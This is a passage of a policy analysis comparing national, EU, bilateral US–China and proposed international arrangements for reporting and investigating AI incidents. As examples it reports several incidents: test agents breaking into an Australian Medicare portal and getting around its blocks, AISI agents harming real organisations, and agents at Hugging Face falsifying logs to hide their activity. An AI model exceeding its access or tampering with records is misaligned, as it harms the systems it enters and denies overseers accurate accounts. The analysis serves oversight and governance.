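These results could change depending on when the reporting period starts. In New York, it starts with the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison written before the final amendments. OpenAI said it had spent the time validating the facts, so its lawyers could argue that it made this determination well after 12 August. That argument would be much harder to make under the EU code's test of reasonable suspicion.

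None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report. New York's was not yet in force. The intrusion would probably not have counted as an incident under either New York's or California's law, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign of a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, as the fourth category requires, although it did get around an Australian portal's blocks.

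The EU code covers cyberattacks, but the Commission would have had to show that this one was serious and explain why European law applied to an unreleased American model that broke into an Australian server. Even the Commission official's broad reading requires some effect on the EU market, and this intrusion had no obvious effect there.

The US federal government's demand of 9 October would probably have covered the case, but it set no deadline in days and came about a month after OpenAI had emailed Australia. China's rules would not have applied to an American developer attacking an Australian site from outside China.

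A timely report under any of these rules would still have gone to authorities in New York, California, the EU or the US federal government, none of which would have had to tell Australia. The EU has the best starting point for fixing this, because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with it. Australia could seek such an arrangement now, but it would learn of incidents reported in the EU only if the Commission chose to share them. An international body could give Australia a right to be notified, as is assumed in the comparison below.

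| | Reporting | Access to evidence | Findings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledges | The firm decides what to disclose, and when | By invitation | The firm need not publish or accept them | Bad publicity, and possible legal action if it deceived consumers |
| National law | To the state's own authorities: four hours for most firms in China, 72 hours in New York, 15 days in California | Inspection in China; none expressly after an incident in California or New York; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | National authorities and courts decide | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
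| EU law | To the AI Office without undue delay, or in 2 to 15 days under the code | Documents, models, weights and hosting infrastructure | The Commission decides, and the EU's courts can review its decisions | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and removal from the EU market |
| Hypothetical international body | To the body and every affected state, by a fixed deadline | Preserved logs and supervised reruns of the model, under managed access | Published, with any objections attached, and binding on the facts | Required fixes, which home states enforce, and market restrictions by other members if they don't |

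## Reviews arranged between governments: British model testing and the US–China incident channel

Governments can also arrange access to each other's AI systems without a treaty or an international body. Britain's AISI tests American models before release, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Both arrangements last only as long as the home state allows them, and in 2026 Washington interrupted the British testing.

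### How AISI gets its access

Britain founded AISI in 2023. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put its budget at nearly $90 million a year, compared with $15 million for CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. By a count they cite, American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one, so almost everything AISI exists to test comes from abroad.

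Developers give AISI access by agreement. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee about "long-standing arrangements" with the major firms (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI appears to have no legal right to demand a model. When Anthropic withheld one in September, British officials expressed concern but did not claim any power to compel the company.

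Government testers have often had extensive access to models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI also had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in April 2026 (Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*). AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so the tests may show capabilities that the released product doesn't allow.

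Such testing carries its own risk. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. AISI had run the exercise 122 times across several models. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI was in much the same position as OpenAI after the Medicare intrusion, because it had run the agents and held the records. A home state could reasonably cite this as a reason to check a model before sending it abroad, although there are no reports that the American officials who intervened in September mentioned it.

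### The export controls of June 2026

The US government had already shown that it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The administration acted against the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a hacking incident linked to China (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

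American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A developer with millions of users cannot easily establish each one's nationality, so a ban on access by foreigners can end up cutting off everyone, as it did in June.

Such a ban would also keep out foreign incident reviewers, even if the developer wanted to admit them. The US government could make an exception for reviewers from friendly governments, but it could also cancel that exception during an investigation.

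### The interruption in September

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access (TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access at the time of release.

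Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly. It may have acted on a request from Washington or become cautious about foreign access after June. Around the same time, it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so it had not stopped working with foreign agencies altogether. The Mythos 5.1 case is therefore weak evidence that the government blocked a willing firm.

In late September, Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company publicly confirmed whether it had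 complied.

A senior American official gave Politico this explanation: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Perhaps the policy already existed, but American authorities had reviewed Astra first and AISI could still test it before release.

The American government may reasonably want to know whether a new model can break into its networks before anyone abroad receives it, and asking to test first is not the same as refusing to let Britain test. But the period before a launch is short. If a firm finishes a model four weeks before release and American testers take all four, AISI gets the model on the same day as customers.

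Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week proposing a leading role for AISI in international AI safety. The dispute undercut his proposal, and his government worked to end it. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the reversal the next day. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

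Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models but did not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By late November Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). A new director could decide whether to repeat the September request without any change in the law.

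### Why a request was enough

The White House asked the companies to withhold their models but is not reported to have ordered them to, so a firm could in theory have refused. But Anthropic had lost its two newest products for almost three weeks in June, and both companies depend on the government's goodwill over chips and contracts, among other things. Given that history, a White House request probably works much like an order, except that the government does not have to defend it in court.

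A British law requiring access would make developers explain any refusal to a regulator and prevent them from withholding a model simply because sharing it was inconvenient. But if American export rules prohibited the transfer, a developer would have to break one country's law or leave the British market. The EU could face the same conflict when it uses its new powers to inspect models, although the US government has not yet tried to block an EU evaluation.

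Even with its access restored, AISI would have had no right to investigate the Medicare intrusion, because its agreements concern models that developers plan to release.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, days before Xi's return visit, American and Chinese officials met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026)).

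The summit ended on 25 September, and both governments published short statements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term. The Chinese text is almost the same but uses "AI"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The Associated Press described China's one-page summary of the summit as light on details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

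| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Incidents covered | "SI incidents", which Bessent described as serious ones | "AI incidents", with no further description |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Other subjects | Testing before release, and human control | Risks and benefits in general |

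Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). So a firm would report to its own government, if at all, and that government would decide whether to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what the recipient should do after an alert.

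Analysts have suggested different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expected an alert when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover an intrusion like the Medicare one if it happened in China, while Chan's would probably exclude it because it did little damage.

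According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A 1971 Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more precise model. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The definition was narrow, but each side knew when it applied. A possible detonation is also much easier to recognise than an AI agent leaving its test environment, which its developer may not know has happened.

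An incident channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI dialogue may have a similar weakness because trade officials run it, and a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt it. Bessent leads for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and their teams prepared the November session within the countries' economic and trade talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

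### The November talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that the two had agreed some minimum limits would be good. When asked what "minimum" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026)).

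The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no terms or timetable. This was still a change of tone from before the September summit, when he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That agreement limits how armed forces use AI but does not help either government learn of an accident at a private company.

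Officials scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. The leaders had left the practical questions about the incident channel to the dialogue, so officials would have to define a reportable incident at that session or a later one.

### Can either government pass on what it does not know?

Lee and Hedlin argue that the channel's most urgent problem is domestic, because neither government gets enough information from its own firms. In the United States, no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. China's government has much more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that power divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning agency and others. Many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a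 company's most advanced models or internal logs.

Both governments have started to respond. The White House task force issued its reporting demand in October, and Chinese officials have visited developers to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Zhipu and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are drafting a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red groups and delay publication of the red ones until a review is complete. These steps weaken the objection only slightly, because none of them yet gives either government a reliable supply of incident reports. Better reporting rules would also help little with China's downloadable models, because whoever runs a model holds its logs.

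Even without good domestic reporting, the channel could still help a victim find out where an intrusion came from. Suppose an agent appears in a Chinese government server and the traffic comes from an American data centre. Beijing could ask Washington whether an American developer was running a test, and Washington could ask the few firms capable of running one. A quick and honest answer might prevent a retaliatory cyberattack. This would depend on the victim noticing the intrusion, which Australia did not do, and on the firm searching its records quickly.

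The firm's records might also be wrong. VOA cites a Reuters report that the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government relying on such records could unknowingly pass on a false account. It could also lie, since a state that had deliberately used an AI agent to attack a rival would have a strong reason to call the attack an accident.

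### What the verification paper offers

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how far the two countries could check each other's claims. The Chinese and Western researchers draw on lessons from past cooperation and argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. This could make agreement possible on cross-border risks where neither would rely on the other's word.

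They begin by turning general aims into concrete claims that someone can check. In the incident channel, for example, the claim "We have told you about every serious incident" is almost impossible to verify, because a reviewer would have to search everything the firm had done. It is much easier to test the claim "This log is the original record of the agent that entered your server."

The paper then sets out oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They broadly correspond to methods in earlier proposals, such as inspectors working under managed access, cryptographic fingerprints of logs, and coded checks on data-centre chips. Reviewers of an incident would probably need to combine them, because someone would still have to read an authenticated log and judge why the agent acted as it did. Because the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify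 logs, a fingerprint would also have to cover each entry as it was written, before an agent could change it.

Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper is therefore better evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on what to study than that their governments would accept inspections.

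### Why rivals may prefer a private channel

A government gives up very little control by using a private channel. Washington can decide which incidents to mention, leave out the model's design and stop sending alerts if Beijing misuses them. An independent reviewer would take some of those decisions away. It might ask for records the government had never seen, and publish a conclusion that the government disliked.

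A president can also defend a bilateral channel at home more easily than review by an international body, because the country gets something back for sharing a secret with its rival. If the United States tells China about an accident, it can expect a similar warning in return, and both countries reduce the risk of a conflict that neither wants. A finding from an international body would help every member, including those with nothing to disclose.

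Status probably matters too. In a two-way channel, China takes part as an equal of the United States, and neither country has to let smaller states judge its companies. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and repeated its support for a central UN role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Beijing can support both because neither the dialogue nor the UN has yet required a Chinese developer to open its records to foreigners.

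The channel commits each government to little, which also limits what it can achieve. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Governments in this kind of dispute could keep up occasional phone calls, but probably not a duty to admit reviewers.

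### What other countries gain and lose

A working US–China channel would benefit other countries mainly by reducing the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding. An AI accident that led two nuclear powers to retaliate against each other would do far more harm to Australia or Kenya than the theft of some statistics. The two governments might also contain a faulty agent sooner if they shared information, and other states could copy their definition of an incident once they had one.

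Other countries would have no right to know what passed through the US–China channel. Triolo suggested an alert after an intrusion in either the United States or China, so an American agent in an Australian server would not trigger one. Even if the United States told China about it, neither would have to tell Australia. The two governments could also agree privately that an incident was closed while a third country was still looking for the cause. The channel might reduce the pressure for an international body, since the two governments could say they already had a system for serious incidents.

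For most countries, separate deals with Washington are a poor substitute for binding international review. Britain had a close alliance, the best-funded testing institute and a royal summit to help restore its access, but its minister would not call the result permanent. A state without those advantages might get nothing, or have to offer an unrelated concession, such as favourable tax rules for American technology companies.

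Great powers have accepted a fairer model in nuclear safety. Governments completed the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. It requires the state where an accident happens to notify the countries that the accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China are both parties. A similar rule for AI would give affected states a right to a warning, but not to the developer's logs.

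## A proposed standards body that would assess governments instead of firms

In the American magazine Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance research group at Oxford University, proposed that governments create a body to set safety standards for AI. The body would check whether each state had put the standards into law, and steer trade in AI towards the states that had. Each government would still regulate its own developers, and the proposal avoids the demand that governments and firms resist most, which is access for foreign inspectors.

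### What Trager proposes

Governments could found the body without a treaty, through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, which Trager thinks would take only months. Members would then agree on standards and write them into their own laws. The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require states to make their firms accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations. When AI systems develop the next generation of AI with little human involvement, the standards could also require strict supervision and a way to stop the process.

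The body would certify states that meet the standards and publicly name those that don't. Members could refuse AI products from firms whose supply chains run through a poorly regulated state, and refuse to sell that state advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. To check compliance, the body would collect data from companies that supply developers with computing power, and leading developers would share some information under agreements with the body.

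Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and he offers the standards body as a realistic first step. He expects both countries to join, especially if their trading partners do.

The idea predates the incidents of 2026. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft but did not write on the company's behalf.

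The 2023 version is more detailed. In one example of a standard, states would license models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm.

The 2023 report also addresses a familiar problem with sanctions. Restricting trade with a rule-breaker hurts the country that imposes the restrictions, so each government prefers to leave it to others. Under one version of the plan, a state could obtain certification only by writing the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply unless a government changed the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that if a large market left, the others might drop the automatic restrictions too, and the arrangement could collapse.

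They recommended that governments agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. Britain held the first AI safety summit that November, but three years later no such organisation exists. Governments may be able to act within the few months Trager estimated, but they seem unlikely to do so.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow them, according to *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London security institute. The FATF can also act quickly, and it adopted new rules on terrorist financing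 within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Countries assess each other in the FATF's "mutual evaluations". The assessors look at results as well as laws, and judge each country against 11 outcomes. A country that falls short may go on the "grey list", and the worst cases go on the "black list". The FATF requires its members to apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving blacklisted countries.

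Private banks apply most of the pressure. A bank that mishandles a high-risk client can face billions of dollars in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. According to Trager, banks often respond by leaving blacklisted countries altogether, and even a grey listing raises costs and discourages investment.

Trager calls the FATF particularly effective at changing what states do, and notes that its membership has grown from 16 to 40. RUSI says more cautiously that grey-listing "can" deter investment. Growing membership is weak evidence of effectiveness, because a government can join and pass the recommended laws without enforcing them. The effect of grey-listing on investment is also hard to isolate, because many listed countries have weak courts or corruption that would deter investors anyway.

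Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This supports linking AI standards to trade, although governments may accept such penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

The FATF has been more lenient with its most powerful members. In recent years it has put members such as Türkiye and South Africa on its grey list, but no G7 state. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, yet the FATF never listed it. Congress passed an ownership law in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. An AI body might be just as reluctant to list the United States.

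Poorer countries might struggle to comply. RUSI argues that the FATF's current campaign against fraud can succeed only if the countries where the fraud originates have the means to act. Under an AI equivalent of the FATF, a country with no developers of its own might still have to write laws and staff a regulator to keep buying chips and models. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the international body to monitor firms on its behalf.

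### How the aviation agency audits governments

ICAO, the UN agency that sets the rules for crash investigations, also audits how well governments supervise aviation. Its auditors check each state's laws and operating rules, and whether officials apply them when they license airlines and resolve safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance. It can also declare a "significant safety concern" if a government seems unable to supervise its airlines or airports properly.

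ICAO relies on its members to act on its audit results. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments of foreign governments and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government doesn't meet ICAO standards. The European Union and China have related policies. A government whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to supervise them well. ICAO also helps states improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

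*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) calls this kind of monitoring "somewhat more intrusive" because the international body may check how governments enforce their rules as well as what the rules say. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear power, since governments restricted nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. This is a good argument for rules on products people use, but it applies less well to an experimental model that was never meant for release, like the OpenAI model that entered the Australian Medicare portal.

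### The Medicare intrusion under Trager's design

The United States would have been responsible for investigating OpenAI, but no single American agency clearly has that job. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a testing framework led by the National Security Agency and a bill that assumes the Commerce Department would receive incident reports. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies' incidents under consumer law. A useful standard would require each state to name one authority and empower it to demand a firm's logs.

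The international body would then check whether American law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. A practical test, from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, is whether a reporting duty names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The body could also ask whether OpenAI had to keep its logs, and whether the American authority had opened an investigation and warned Australia. It would probably also assess Australia, including the public mailbox where OpenAI's warning sat unread.

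The body would not read the logs itself. Australia might learn that a competent authority had examined whether the agent took credentials, but not what that authority found. The standards could fix this by requiring the home state to share its findings with the affected state.

Trager argues that the body could easily verify whether a state had adopted the standards, such as a requirement that firms report AI incidents, without visiting the firms, because laws are public. But much of American AI policy in 2026 is not in public laws, including the rules for testing frontier models. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a former White House adviser complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. The Commerce Department's testing centre was reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period.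 An assessor would also have to decide whether the White House task force's demand for incident reports, which specified no penalties, counts as a legal duty.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows how such grading might work, with a scorecard that sorts governments' rules for AI agents into five tiers. The top tier requires rules specific to agents, limits on their permissions, human oversight, a way to trace what they did, and evidence of regulatory action. Its measure of cross-border enforcement relies on public searches, which cannot reveal a secret framework or show whether a regulator read a firm's logs carefully.

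If the United States had done nothing about the Medicare intrusion, the body could have recorded the failure and pressed for changes, and members could have restricted AI trade if nothing improved. If the failure had to wait for the next scheduled assessment, this might have taken years, and OpenAI could have deleted the logs by then. One neglected case would probably not be enough to put a country on a list. The design is better suited to correcting a government that routinely fails to investigate than to finding out what happened in a particular incident.

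### Whether market pressure would work on the United States

The United States does much of the enforcing in finance and aviation, where banks fear losing access to the dollar and airlines fear losing their American routes. In AI, the United States would be one of the main targets of the pressure, and its companies supply most of the leading models and chips. A small country that banned uncertified AI would deprive its own businesses and hospitals of the best models, while American developers would lose one market.

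AI also has no close equivalent of the banks that enforce the FATF's rules. The large cloud providers come nearest, but most are American and would have to enforce the rules against their own country. Imports of AI are harder to control as well. A carmaker could use an uncertified model to help design a car without leaving any trace of it in the car, and anyone can download an open model.

Trager replies that American companies depend on foreign suppliers. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Germany supplies precision optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan provide essential materials. If these countries acted together, they could seriously damage American AI development.

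They would find this leverage hard to use. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security, and American export rules already apply to some foreign goods made with American technology. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন* cites a Reuters report that the State Department was preparing to press allies in its AI initiatives to choose sides in the AI competition. Some governments might also need new legal powers. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) identifies gaps between American and allied export controls.

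Export controls can have gaps, too. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a report that Chinese manufacturers were upgrading older Dutch machines to make more advanced chips. Withholding new machines would also take time to work, because data centres could keep running the chips they already had.

Countries could instead use their power as customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. These conditions would apply to each firm, so customers who lost one developer's models could switch to a competitor's. Trager's plan would assess whole countries, so if the United States failed, customers would lose every American model. A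 developer that had cooperated fully would be punished for its government's failure, though it might then lobby Washington, as American chemical companies once did.

The United States might also join voluntarily. It backed the FATF from the start, and if it helped found an AI body, it could help write the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves seats for the states with the most advanced nuclear technology. Some industry leaders want something similar. According to Regroup Playbook, Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a "global standards body" over the summer, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on shared international standards.

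On 30 November, Amodei also called for a federal law that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations and give independent experts the same access as a company's employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If Congress passed such a law, the United States might meet the body's standards with few further changes. Trager's design also addresses part of the White House's objection to global governance, because Americans would still write American rules, though the administration could still object to foreigners assessing those rules. This route to American membership is more plausible than a trade ban, but it depends on the United States already wanting most of what the standards require.

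Other countries could begin without the United States. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can draft standards that rival powers would not propose to each other. The members would mostly be certifying each other, though, until the United States and China joined.

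A threat to withhold advanced chips would put little extra pressure on China, because the United States already restricts its access to them. An offer to restore access might be more persuasive, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be only one of several conditions for receiving such exports. Trager names the Chinese company Tencent among the developers whose agents have hacked their own companies or outsiders, so China has its own incidents to manage. Foreign assessors could read China's laws, but they would struggle to find out how its regulators had treated a particular firm.

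### International inspectors or audited limits

An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have its own inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question employees, and use AI systems to search company records for possible violations. If their mandate had covered incidents, such inspectors could have read the Medicare agent's logs and told Australia whether the agent had taken credentials.

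An outside inspector would also be more believable than a home regulator. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections with those of a lift. Trager and colleagues quote him as saying that if a sign said the building's owner had inspected the lift, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Under Trager's design, the home state would be in a similar position to the owner when it assured a victim that it had investigated its own leading company.

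The IAEA is a limited precedent for an AI agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it checks the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, so the treaty does not require the leading nuclear powers to accept the kind of checks an AI agency would need to make on the leading AI powers. The nuclear powers also shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, whereas in AI they compete with each other. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators, partly because, they write, some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

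*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Just Security, a website on law and national security, published both articles.

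Whether restraint is rational depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose each prefers mutual restraint to a race and would hold back if it were sure the other was doing so. Audits could then make restraint safe by showing each government that the other was holding back. But if a government's first choice is to race ahead while its rival holds back, it has a reason to cheat, and audits would have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Trump's promise not to stifle AI suggests that he highly values the American lead.

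The United States may lose less from restraint than he fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, which would make an agreement with China less necessary.

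| | Trager's standards body | Agency with inspectors | Audited limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a firm | Home regulators and outside evaluators | International inspectors | Independent auditors |
| What the United States gives up | Freedom to regulate as little as it likes | Control over foreign access to its firms | Some speed, and possibly part of its lead |
| What China gives up | Some privacy about how it regulates its firms | Control over foreign access to its firms | Some speed, and possibly a chance to catch up |
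| What Australia would gain after an intrusion | Pressure on the United States to investigate | An independent account, if the mandate covers incidents | Little, unless the audits also cover incidents |

The standards body Trager proposes requires the least of both powers, so it is the easiest of the three to accept, but it gives a victim the weakest account of an incident. Its standards could improve that account by requiring the home state to admit an observer from the affected state to its investigation, as aviation rules already do for some countries after a crash. The observer would need managed access to the logs and an exemption from any American export rule that blocked that access.
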